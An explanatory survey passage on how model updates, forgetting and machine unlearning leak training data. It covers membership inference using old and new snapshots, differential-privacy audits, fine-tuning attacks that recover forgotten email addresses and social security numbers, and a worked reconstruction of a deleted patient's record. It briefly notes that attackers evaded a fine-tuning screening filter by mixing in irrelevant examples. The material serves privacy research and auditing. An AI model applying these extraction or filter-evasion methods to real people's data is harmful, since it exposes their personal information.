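Jagielski and colleagues tested the loss-based attacks on pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset), small photographs (CIFAR-10), shopping histories and film reviews. The models ranged from a single-layer classifier to BERT, an early language model. Half the records in each test came from the update and half were similar records the model had never seen, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

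On the clothing pictures, when the update contained ten records, the attacker's accuracy rose from 52% with the new model alone to 79% with both the old and new models. When the update contained 320 records, accuracy with both models was 70%. Each record stood out more in a smaller update, as one would expect from the running average.

These figures are for an attacker who can set a threshold from a pool of records of which half are known to come from the update. This favours the attacker. A more realistic attacker trains and updates one imitation model, then uses the threshold that works best on it. In a comparison that used only the plain loss scores, this made little difference. On the clothing pictures, the ratio score was right 72% of the time with the imitation model's threshold and 71% with the threshold set from the pool.

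A longer series let the attacker estimate when a photograph was added. In one test, the attacker had to say whether a photograph was in any update and, if so, which one. With two updates of 250 photographs, the attack was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With eight updates, it was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The exact update was harder to identify among eight, but the attack went from about twice as accurate as guessing to about six times as accurate.

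One way to test whether a record was in any update is to compare each neighbouring pair of snapshots, and another is to compare only the first and last. The first method worked better on the photographs and the second on the shopping histories. The shopping-history models trained on all their accumulated data at every update, so a record's loss could keep falling long after it arrived, and the first and last snapshots would capture that fall. The second result therefore need not conflict with the isolation property.

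Developers can choose whether to include old data when they continue training a model, and the safer choice varied. For small updates, training on the new data alone generally leaked more than training on all the data so far. For large updates of the photograph model, training on all the data leaked more, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the higher learning rate they used in that case.

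Updates also leaked more when the new data differed sharply from the old. In one experiment, a model learned to tell animals from vehicles using 5,000 pictures and was then updated with 50 more. When the new pictures moved from cats to birds and from aeroplanes to cars, the attack's accuracy rose from 56% for the mildest version of the shift to 69% for the most drastic. For a gentler change, from cats to dogs and from cars to lorries, it fell from 69% to 56%. Both the members and the non-members came from the new kind of data, so the result measures the exposure of individual records. The newsgroup experiment by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues could not separate that exposure from the model learning a new subject.

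### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Developers can run the same attacks on their own systems to check a differential privacy guarantee. If an attack raises false alarms at rate α and misses the record at rate β, the guarantee requires that

e^ε ≥ (1 − δ − β) / α

Suppose an attack detects a canary in 5% of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. With a negligible δ, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so ε must be at least 1.6. This would disprove a developer's guarantee of ε = 1, and the developer would have to look for a mistake. An audit of this kind cannot confirm a guarantee, even if it finds no violation.

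Michel and colleagues audited a one-layer classifier on Fashion-MNIST with a guarantee of ε = 8. They divided its training into two, five or ten phases, each with new data, and released a snapshot after each phase. For every audit, they repeated the training 1,900 times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to insert the canary in one chosen phase. The canary was the real picture with the most unusual gradient among 1,000 candidates.

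The white-box attack gave the highest lower bound on ε at every number of snapshots, and it was the only one whose bound stayed above zero as the number grew. The table gives the bounds for five snapshots and results for stricter guarantees. The last column shows how often the attack scored a random run with the canary above a random run without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Ranking score at ε = 8 |
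|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, phase known | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.623 |
| White-box, phase unknown | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.608 |
| Loss difference, phase known | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.534 |
| Loss ratio, phase known | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.533 |
| Final snapshot only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.509 |

The attack on the final snapshot was LiRA, a strong standard method that compares the model's confidence in a record with that of reference models trained without it. LiRA failed to detect the canary, even though these audits inserted it in the last of the five phases, so later training could not have diluted it. The canary was detected only when the attack also used the snapshot from before the insertion.

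Knowing the phase raised the white-box bound from 0.41 to 0.49 at ε = 8 but made no real difference at ε = 4. An auditor always knows the phase because they chose it, while an outsider might infer it, for example from the date someone subscribed to a service. Later insertions also gave the white-box attack higher bounds, so the table shows this attack under favourable conditions.

The audit's bound of 0.49 is far below the guarantee's ε of 8. Part of the gap comes from the number of runs, because with 1,900 runs at 98% confidence, even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above about 4.6. The rest may mean that the model leaks less than the guarantee allows, or that the attack misses some of the leakage.

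In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on public clothing pictures, then made ten private updates of 64 records each. Without privacy noise, the white-box attack separated the runs almost perfectly, with a ranking score close to 1.0. Comparing the losses of the first and last snapshots scored about 0.80. With privacy noise at ε = 1, the white-box score dropped to 0.60 and the loss-based scores to between 0.51 and 0.53. The noise removed most of the attack's advantage, even though the attacker could see every snapshot.

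Jagielski and colleagues came closer to the theoretical limit using only loss-based attacks. For ε guarantees between 0.12 and 1.09, their lower bounds were within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the promised ε when the update used only new data, but were zero when it used all the data. Update size probably explains much of the difference from the newer audit. Their updates contained 100 records, while the newer audit trained in batches of 4,096, where one record has far less influence.

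### Where isolation breaks down

To isolate a record's effect on a trained model, an attacker needs the snapshot from immediately before the record was inserted, and the record must not return in later phases. Real systems often violate these conditions. Many developers keep old records in the training mix to prevent forgetting, so each later update may contain some evidence of the record, and no single pair of snapshots captures all of it. Spreading the evidence across updates doesn't necessarily protect the record. For the running average, Michel and colleagues showed that an attacker can add up the evidence when copies of a record arrive in several known batches.

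The mathematics also assumes that there is only one training step between snapshots and that the step doesn't depend on earlier gradients. In practice, companies release snapshots after thousands of steps, and common training methods use earlier gradients in each step. The five-phase audits treated the 500 steps in each phase as one large step. This approximation can weaken the attack, but the lower bound is still valid because it comes from measured error rates.

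All the models in these audits were small, yet the main set of audits still took about 48 hours on one graphics card. Nobody could retrain a large language model 1,900 times, so auditors increasingly put many canaries into a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) outlines how this approach developed. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) explains that canaries in the same run can interfere with one another, making each one harder to detect. Michel and colleagues suggest giving each canary its own phase, but they have not tested this.

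Old snapshots can also help a single-run audit. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaced LiRA's reference models with pictures similar to the canary, to estimate how a model would respond to the canary if it had never been trained on it. The attack worked better when those pictures were run through an early snapshot, from before the model began to memorise individual examples. An auditor can easily save such a snapshot, but an outsider has one only if the developer released it.

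### Large language models

Membership inference is harder on large language models because they see most of their training text only a few times. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the signal from each record weakens as models grow and train on more data for fewer passes, so some recent attacks test whether a whole dataset was used in training. The strongest attacks need many reference models, which limits the scale of the experiments. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one such attack, LiRA, on models with up to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

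Many earlier results are also unreliable because the members and non-members tested often differed in subtle ways unrelated to training. Methods that never used the model could outperform published attacks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using snapshots saved during training. Text used for training just before a snapshot comes from the same source as text used just after it, so any difference in how the snapshot responds to them reflects whether the model had been trained on them by then. The benchmark covers open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

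Fine-tuned models are much more exposed, because the attacker can compare them with the base model. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tests an attack on two diffusion language models, which fill in several missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. The attack's average ranking scores rose from 0.609 and 0.638 with only the fine-tuned models to 0.902 and 0.942 with the snapshots from before fine-tuning as well. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) applies the same comparison to the more common left-to-right models. It focuses on the words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, since both versions usually do well on the easy ones, and it needs no additional training.

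Each of these fine-tuning attacks uses one pair of snapshots, so none follows a large language model through several updates. The evidence that a longer series can reveal when a record arrived still comes from the running average and from small models.

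## How later training hides or brings back data learned earlier

Each update to a model can overwrite traces of earlier training data, so catastrophic forgetting could protect that data by accident. This might make old records harder to find for most attackers, who have only the current model, though someone who saved the right earlier snapshots can keep using them indefinitely. Experiments show that the traces do fade, but some return when the model trains on similar data. The methods developers use to reduce forgetting can also preserve private details along with useful skills.

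### How quickly traces fade

A model can get worse at an old task and still carry detectable traces of individual records from it. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar et al., 2022) therefore measures forgetting by an attack's success rate. A model has forgotten a record at level α after k steps if that rate is at most α when the attack is run k training steps after the record was last used. For membership inference on a balanced test, α = 50% means the attacker does no better than guessing.

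The team trained pairs of models that differed only in that one of each pair also saw a small set of planted records. It then continued training both models on ordinary data while testing how well an attack could tell them apart. In one version, the team included the planted records from the start and later removed them, much as a company might train on private data and then fine-tune on something else. In another, the records appeared at a single point in the middle of a long training run.

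For speech and language models, the measure was exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

Exposure measures how high a canary ranks when all possible canaries are sorted by how well the model predicts them, and each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0, roughly the top 1 in 16,000, when the team removed them from the training data. After 10,000 more training steps, their exposure was 5.6, or about 1 in 50. After another 40,000, it was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen.

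In a language model with 110 million weights, exposure fell to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps, but it had only reached 2 before that, so the fall is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. A photograph classifier was shown planted pictures ten times each halfway through training. After ten more passes through the data, or about 50,000 steps, roughly 65% of the pictures that the attack flagged were planted, compared with 50% for guessing.

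Repetition slowed forgetting. Pictures planted ten times were easier to detect after nearly 20,000 steps than pictures planted once were after 200. Unusual pictures, which even a fully trained model predicts poorly, were also forgotten more slowly. So were records planted just before a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate, because the later steps were too small to overwrite them quickly.

The mathematics is simplest for a model that only estimates an average. Suppose two training runs begin with opposite records, v and −v, and then both take k steps on random records from the same normal distribution. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the Rényi divergence between the two possible results, a measure of how easily an attacker can tell them apart, is at most

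(2a / k) vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here a is a setting of the measure, called its order, and Σ describes how much ordinary records vary. Doubling the number of later steps halves the limit, and making the record twice as extreme quadruples it.

This protection depends on the attacker not knowing which records came afterwards. An attacker who knows all the other training data and its order, as few outsiders do, can rerun the training with and without the record and see which result matches the actual model. On a small classifier of clothing pictures, this attack was right 97% of the time for records that the model had last seen 90 or more passes earlier.

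An early record can also cause a system to make a choice that later data never reverses. The researchers constructed an example with k-means, a method that sorts points into a fixed number of groups. When the data had three natural clusters but the method allowed only two groups, one outlier could determine which clusters merged. After more data arrived, an attacker could still infer the outlier's presence with 97% accuracy.

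Timing is the main difficulty for systems that keep learning. Jagielski and colleagues recommend leaving thousands of training steps between a record's last use and the model's release. But a developer who updates a model every night to cover the day's events releases it when that day's records are most exposed. In the tests, the attacker had no snapshot of the model from just after the records were planted, so the forgetting they measured offers no protection from someone who saved one.

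### Addresses that surface later

The canaries in the language model were random tokens, so little in the later training text resembled them. Real personal details resemble one another much more, because people share surnames, employers and email providers. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested what happens when similar details appear later in training.

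The researchers inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. The addresses came from Enron, an American energy company whose staff emails a US regulator had made public. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on this text and saved a snapshot after every tenth of the training. They then gave each snapshot 25,000 short prompts of ordinary web text and searched the output for addresses from the training data.

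The model produced some addresses in the first snapshot after it trained on them, which is immediate memorisation. Up to a third of the memorised addresses appeared only in a later snapshot's output, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. Late in training, assisted memorisation was more common than immediate memorisation, with average rates of 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. The model also began producing some addresses again after it had stopped. Two newer models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, showed the same pattern, while smaller versions of GPT-2 showed less of it.

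To test whether these addresses would have surfaced anyway, the team took four of them and repeated the intervening training seven times for each, using different text. The addresses surfaced in 36% of these runs on average, so the choice of later text mattered. The team then removed later passages that overlapped with the names in the addresses and trained again. Of 177 addresses that had surfaced late, only 10 still did.

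A customer's email address could therefore stay hidden for months, then appear after an update that mentions other people with the same surname. The experiment removed the later text but kept the original address in the training data, so it does not show how many addresses the model could have assembled from a name and a common email format without training on them. The owner of the address is exposed either way, but only a memorized address is evidence that the model retained old data.

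Adding data also increased leakage when the team retrained from the same base model each time. They trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on two tenths, and so on. With some randomness in the choice of each token, the model trained on all the addresses revealed 283, compared with 57 for the model trained on half. It also revealed about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone, so adding other people's addresses increased leakage of those already in the data.

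### Restoring forgotten data on purpose

An attacker can also supply the similar data. The attack in *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) needs access to a fine-tuning service and a few real records from the model's original training data, perhaps from an earlier leak. The attacker trains the model on sentences such as "the email address of John Smith is …", stops before the model memorises these examples, and then uses the same wording to ask about other people.

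To test this under known conditions, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on private data and then on Wikipedia text until it had apparently forgotten the private data. They then fine-tuned it on 30 pairs, such as a name and an email address. The table shows the share of details about people outside those pairs that the largest model, GPT-2 XL, returned correctly.

| Detail sought | Number of targets | Before the attack | After the attack |
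|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in the Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Only those outside Enron's own domain | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in court judgments | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The first row exaggerates the attack's success because many Enron addresses follow a pattern that a model can apply to any name. The last row is better evidence of recovered memory. Nine-digit numbers have no such pattern, yet the count of correct numbers rose from about 1 to about 34.

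The researchers compared how each layer of the smallest GPT-2 model represented the private pairs at different stages. The Wikipedia training had changed the last layer substantially but left most earlier layers largely intact. Fine-tuning on 0.1% of the pairs brought the last layer close to its original state, even for pairs that the attacker did not supply. In this model at least, much of the forgetting was a loss of access to information that the weights still held.

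Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's public service recovered 699 of 1,000 Enron addresses, while prompts designed to get around the model's refusals recovered none. Guessing from the pattern probably explains part of the fine-tuning result too, but may not explain all of it. Llama 2, whose developer said it had removed data from sites with a lot of personal information, returned no correct Enron addresses after fine-tuning on 100 examples, though it should have guessed at least a few if the pattern were enough.

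Both commercial models are now old, and the GPT-2 tests simulated forgetting with one extra round of training. Chen and colleagues recommend that providers screen the data customers upload for fine-tuning, but they note that attackers could get past an early screening system for GPT-4 by mixing in irrelevant examples.

### The onion effect

Removing some records from the training data can also make others more exposed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used a membership inference attack (LiRA) to measure how easily an attacker could detect each of the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs, retrained, and ran the attack again on the rest.

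With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 non-member in 10,000, the attack originally detected 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 pictures that were later kept. After the removal and retraining, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. Removing the most exposed layer of pictures had exposed another layer, which is why the effect is compared to an onion.

Experiments ruled out three simpler explanations. Measurement noise was tiny, since 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same across two separate sets of 100,000 models. The smaller dataset was not the cause, because removing 5,000 random pictures barely changed the attack's success. The removal also did not simply free up room in the model for memorising other pictures, because the remaining originals stayed just as exposed when the researchers replaced the removed pictures with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled ones.

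The best explanation is that an unusual picture can hide similar ones that are slightly less unusual. For one target, removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Removing pictures chosen at random had a much weaker effect.

Borkar and colleagues found the same layering in language models. They removed from the training data every address they had extracted from GPT-2 XL, retrained from the base model and extracted again with the same prompts. New addresses kept appearing until the fourth round. Most of these had been close to extraction from the start, since the original model predicted them better than the addresses that never appeared.

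These experiments retrained models after removing data, but any developer who drops old records at each retraining changes the dataset in a similar way. An audit therefore applies only to the exact data used to train the model it tested. A customer whose record was safe in the spring model may be exposed by the summer one, even if neither the record nor the training method has changed.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

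Evidence that learned data fades is compatible with evidence that it can be recovered, because the two come from different tests. Jagielski and colleagues measured how hard it was to detect planted records as training continued on ordinary data. Borkar and colleagues looked for data that shared names with later text, and Chen and colleagues deliberately trained the model to retrieve a type of detail. Extraction also has a threshold. If an address is the model's second choice, it may not appear in the output until a small change in the weights makes it the first choice.

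Failure to extract a record today is therefore poor evidence that its influence has gone. The result also depends on how the tester samples text from the model. Borkar and colleagues recovered far more addresses by sampling from the 40 most likely tokens than by always taking the most likely one. They recommend that audits cover data from every stage of training, including old records that earlier tests failed to extract. Where customers can fine-tune a model, the tester should also fine-tune it on a few records similar to the old data, then try to extract that data.

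*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, similarly distinguishes performance from privacy. A model may start to misclassify an example it once memorised, but that example can still be easier to detect than a typical one.

### Replay and the store of old examples

Developers usually want a model to keep what it has learned, which works against the accidental protection that forgetting can give to earlier data. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay, the reuse of old examples in new training, as particularly practical for large language models because it works on the data and combines easily with LoRA. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying original training data greatly reduced forgetting.

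The privacy risk depends on whose data the developer replays. Jupiter-N's developers could reuse part of the later training data from its base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, because that data was already public (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). A hospital has to keep patients' records to replay them, which the review *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) treats as a serious privacy problem. Someone who steals the stored records gets the original data without having to attack the model.

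Replay should also slow forgetting in the privacy sense, since the model sees the stored records repeatedly. *Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification* (2026) directly measured vulnerability to membership inference in a system that recognises people by how they walk and learns new people over time. But the system became slightly less vulnerable as the share of replayed data rose from zero to 30%, which the paper attributes to the network processing more data. This result comes from a single, specialised system, and the test did not cover theft of the stored records.

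The store can also be sabotaged. *Amnesia* (2026) describes an insider who controls only which stored examples the model is trained on again, and chooses them to make the model forget as much as possible without alerting an auditor.

### Replay from a generative model

Generative replay replaces the store of old data with a model that produces imitations of it. This removes the most obvious target for an attacker, but the generator may have memorised real records. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, memorise individual training images and can reproduce them. One of the models it tested had shown no sign of overfitting, according to its developers. The survey *Security and Privacy on Generative Data in AIGC* (2023) reports a general view that generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, tend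 not to memorise under normal training.

The choice matters because researchers now use diffusion models for replay. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) trains each new model to imitate every step of the old one's image generation, as well as the finished images. If the old model has memorised a patient's scan, this closer imitation could make the new model's copy more accurate. A language model that writes its own replay text, as Nemotron did for part of Jupiter-N's training, could also reproduce a memorised passage and then be trained on it again.

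*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) measured forgetting, on its own scale, at 4.23 without replay, 1.90 with replay of real past experience and 2.02 with replay of generated experience, so the generated experience worked almost as well. It also tested the privacy of a compact summary of how the features of the old data vary together, which the method keeps instead of the records. With 600 samples, noise set for a privacy guarantee of ε = 8 barely distorted the summary, and a membership inference attack did no better than chance.

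Small datasets are much harder to protect in this way. One record can change the summary by at most 2/n, where n is the number of samples. That limit is 30 times as large with 20 samples as with 600, so the same guarantee needs 30 times as much noise. The guarantee at ε = 8 is also weak by itself, so the evidence of protection comes mainly from the failure of one particular attack.

### Penalties and frozen weights

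Elastic weight consolidation stores no examples. *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions* (2024) gives its rule for learning task B after task A:

θ_B = the θ that minimises L_B(θ) + λ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ F (θ − θ_A)

L_B is the error on the new data, and θ_A holds the weights after training on the old task. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F contains an importance score for each weight, estimated from the old data.

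Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the new data alone would move it to 1, with an error of (θ − 1)². With λ = 1, the weight settles at 1/(1 + F), where F is its importance. It moves to 0.8 if F is 0.25, but only to 0.1 if F is 9. The formula does not distinguish a weight that supports grammar from one that helps the model recall a phone number, so it protects both if both matter for predicting the old data.

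The formula is presented without attack results for this method. In the learning-rate experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, old records stayed detectable for longer when later training changed the weights less, which suggests that this method may have the same effect. The method also requires the developer to keep θ_A, the complete old snapshot, during the new training. A thief who copied both the snapshot and the new model could compare them to reveal the update's data.

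Adding new capacity preserves even more of what the model learned earlier. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights untouched, so anyone with the files can detach it and attack the original model directly.

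## Removing a person's data can expose it

When someone asks a company to delete their data from a model, the company has to produce a new version without that data. Deletion is therefore an update, and anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them, as in the attacks on added data. The new version may reveal nothing about the person by itself, but if the company removed only one record, every difference between the two versions comes from that record or from randomness in training.

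### Recovering a record from two regressions

The problem is easiest to see in least-squares regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Put each person's features in a row of a table X and the outcomes in a list Y. The best weights, β⁺, satisfy

XᵀX β⁺ = XᵀY

XᵀX is the second-moment matrix. For each pair of features, it holds their product added up over everyone in the data. Now suppose a person with features x and outcome y leaves. The new weights, β⁻, satisfy

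(XᵀX − x xᵀ) β⁻ = XᵀY − x y

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

XᵀX (β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted person. An attacker who knows both sets of weights and the matrix can calculate the left-hand side, which is the person's features multiplied by that number. The attack fails only if the error is zero, because then the weights do not change.

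Suppose a clinic predicts yearly costs, in hundreds of pounds, from the number of visits. Each record has two features: a constant 1, which sets the baseline, and the number of visits.

| Patient | Constant | Visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 8.8 |

With all four patients, the weights are (−1.1, 1.6). Patient D asks for deletion and the clinic retrains, which gives (0, 1). The difference is (−1.1, 0.6), and the rows of the matrix are (4, 12) and (12, 50). The attacker calculates

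4 × (−1.1) + 12 × 0.6 = 2.8

12 × (−1.1) + 50 × 0.6 = 16.8

The constant must be 1, so the attacker divides both numbers by 2.8 and learns that D made 6 visits. The 2.8 is also the new model's error on D. The new model predicts a cost of 6, so D's real cost was 8.8.

An outsider would normally have to estimate the matrix from similar public records. If the estimated averages per person are (1, 3.2) and (3.2, 13), but the true ones are (1, 3) and (3, 12.5), the same calculation gives 5.2 visits instead of 6. Larger public samples reduce this error.

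Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested this attack on income data from three American states. They trained a model, deleted one person's record, retrained the model from scratch and tried to reconstruct the record, then repeated this for each person in the private data. The attacker had the model's weights from before and after the deletion, and public records from the same population. The reconstructions were almost perfect, although the paper plots their similarity to the original records and gives no single success rate. A strong membership inference attack on one version of these models did little better than guessing, so the deletion created most of the risk.

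For other kinds of model, the attack replaces XᵀX with a matrix that describes how the error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the change in weights by this matrix gives approximately the deleted record's gradient, which the attacker uses to reconstruct the record. Bertran and colleagues recovered recognisable copies of deleted photographs, digits and clothing pictures this way. Their models had only one trained layer, and the photograph classifiers were right at most about half the time. The attack also relies on records being removed one at a time and on the attacker having access to the weights.

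### Attacks that see only the model's answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker less access in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. (This is a different Chen from the one who worked on *The Janus Interface*.) The attacker can query both versions of the model for their probabilities, and wants to know whether a particular record was in the first version's training data but not the second's.

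The attacker uses imitation models, as Salem and colleagues did, but retrains them with known records deleted rather than new ones added. The attacker then trains a separate classifier on how the probabilities change for deleted records and for records that were never used. In the main experiments, the attacker trained 20 imitation models on 5,000 records each and made 100 versions of each model, with one record deleted per version. The table gives the chance that the attack scores a deleted record above an unused one; random guessing would give 0.5.

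| Data | Model | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Logistic regression | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| Census income | Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Census income | Small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Instagram check-ins | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Handwritten digits | Small image network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Photographs | ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
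| Photographs | DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Decision trees were especially vulnerable, probably because removing one record can change the tree's structure. Two of the neural networks revealed almost nothing. A model that passes an ordinary membership inference test can still leak information when it processes a deletion, as the decision tree did.

People whose data remains can also lose some privacy. When Chen and colleagues turned the attack on the remaining records, it did better than an attack on the old version alone but always scored below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that people who request deletion have usually had access to both versions, so they could use their request to investigate who else is in the data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the attack to sort records into deleted, retained and never used. In tests covering five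 deletion methods and six datasets, it found that deletion can make retained records easier to detect.

### Extracting deleted text from language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that a language model's old version can help an attacker recover deleted text. The "gold standard" is exact unlearning, which usually means retraining the model without the deleted data. Many researchers consider it the safest way to remove data.

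The attack chooses tokens with the formula that Brzozowski and colleagues used on fine-tuned models, but treats the old version as the model that had seen the data. It therefore favours tokens to which the old version gives a much higher probability than the new one does.

The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, two models from 2023, on several datasets. They then removed a tenth of the data and repeated the fine-tuning from the original public weights. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted sentence, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, and had to reproduce the rest exactly. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

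| Deleted text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

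In another test, on invented medical notes, the attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker recovered 14% of the notes exactly with the old version and 21% with both versions. The new version alone reproduced none of them.

Deletion therefore worked well against anyone who had only the new model. The additional risk came from people who had kept the old model, who could already extract some of the text without the new one. The attack helped most when the old model had memorised the text moderately well, and its advantage shrank as the old model trained on the text more times.

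These tests repeated only the fine-tuning, so they do not cover removing a document from the much larger body of text used in a model's first stage of training.

### When other data depends on the deleted record

Deletion is harder in a system that keeps learning, because later versions build on earlier ones. Suppose a record entered a model in the third of twenty rounds of continued training. Every later round started from weights that the record had influenced. To remove it exactly, the developer must go back to the snapshot saved after round two and repeat rounds three to twenty without the record. Without that snapshot, the developer has to start from the beginning.

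Sharded training, known as SISA, reduces the amount of retraining needed. It divides the data at random into groups called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the models that used it. This gives the same result as full retraining if deletion requests do not depend on what earlier versions of the models revealed. But people may ask for deletion because they dislike what a model revealed about them.

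Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* how the guarantee can fail. In their example, the data contains two copies of every record, divided at random among three shards. Each shard's model answers correctly only for the records in that shard, and the combined system answers by majority vote. The system gets a record right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If everyone whose record it gets right asks for deletion, both copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would divide the remaining data at random again, and the new system would get about two-thirds of it right. The system left after the deletions differs because it still reflects the original random division.

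Gupta and colleagues confirmed the failure in experiments on image classifiers with two or six shards. They guessed that each picture belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the pictures they had assigned to half of the shards. The models' accuracy showed which shards the researchers had targeted, whereas full retraining would have hidden this.

Even full retraining can fail to hide a deleted record if that record influenced which others remain. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, give an example in which the model publishes the sum of its data. One possible dataset contains −2, −1 and 2, and the other contains −2, 1 and 2, so the first release is −1 or 1. Everyone whose number has the same sign as that release then asks for deletion. The retrained model publishes 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An attacker who sees only this final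 number, and knows how people respond, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

A model might reveal that one member of a small group was in its training data, and other members might then ask for their data to be removed. The next version of the model would represent that group badly, which could reveal that the first person had been in the data even after their record was deleted.

The same problem arises when people add data in response to a model, which the definition of Gupta and colleagues also allows. Suppose a chatbot reveals a detail about a customer, other users discuss it in later chats, and the company trains on those chats. Removing the customer's original record would still leave the detail in the training data. The company would also have to find and remove those chats, even though other people wrote them.

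Some deletion methods also save partial calculations to speed up later requests. Chourasia and Shah prove that such a method can meet a standard guarantee for each release, yet completely reveal the deleted record over a long enough series of releases. The saved calculations still depend on the record, so each new release can reveal a little more about it.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain circumstances. For example, the right can apply when someone withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. The article does not say how to apply the right to a trained model, so whether it applies depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

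The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it directly, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

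A public copy of the previous version would plausibly be one of those means. The computer scientists Chourasia and Shah take a narrower view of the right to erasure, arguing that it does not cover attacks that compare releases from before and after a deletion, because these attacks use information published before the request. Their view, which is not a court ruling, would leave the person exposed to every attack described above that uses both versions.

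### Batching, withdrawal and noise

Developers can process several deletions at once, so that the change between model versions mixes those people's data. In least-squares regression, the attacker's calculation then produces a sum of the deleted records, each multiplied by the new model's error on it. A record with a large error can still dominate that sum.

On the check-in data, Chen and colleagues found that deleting ten of 5,000 records at once reduced the attack's score against logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842. When they also added ten new records, the score was 0.940, so adding data did not clearly improve the protection. Deleting in batches may help even less with text. Wu and colleagues found that the amount deleted made little difference to extraction, probably because the attacker already had part of each passage and could work on one passage at a time.

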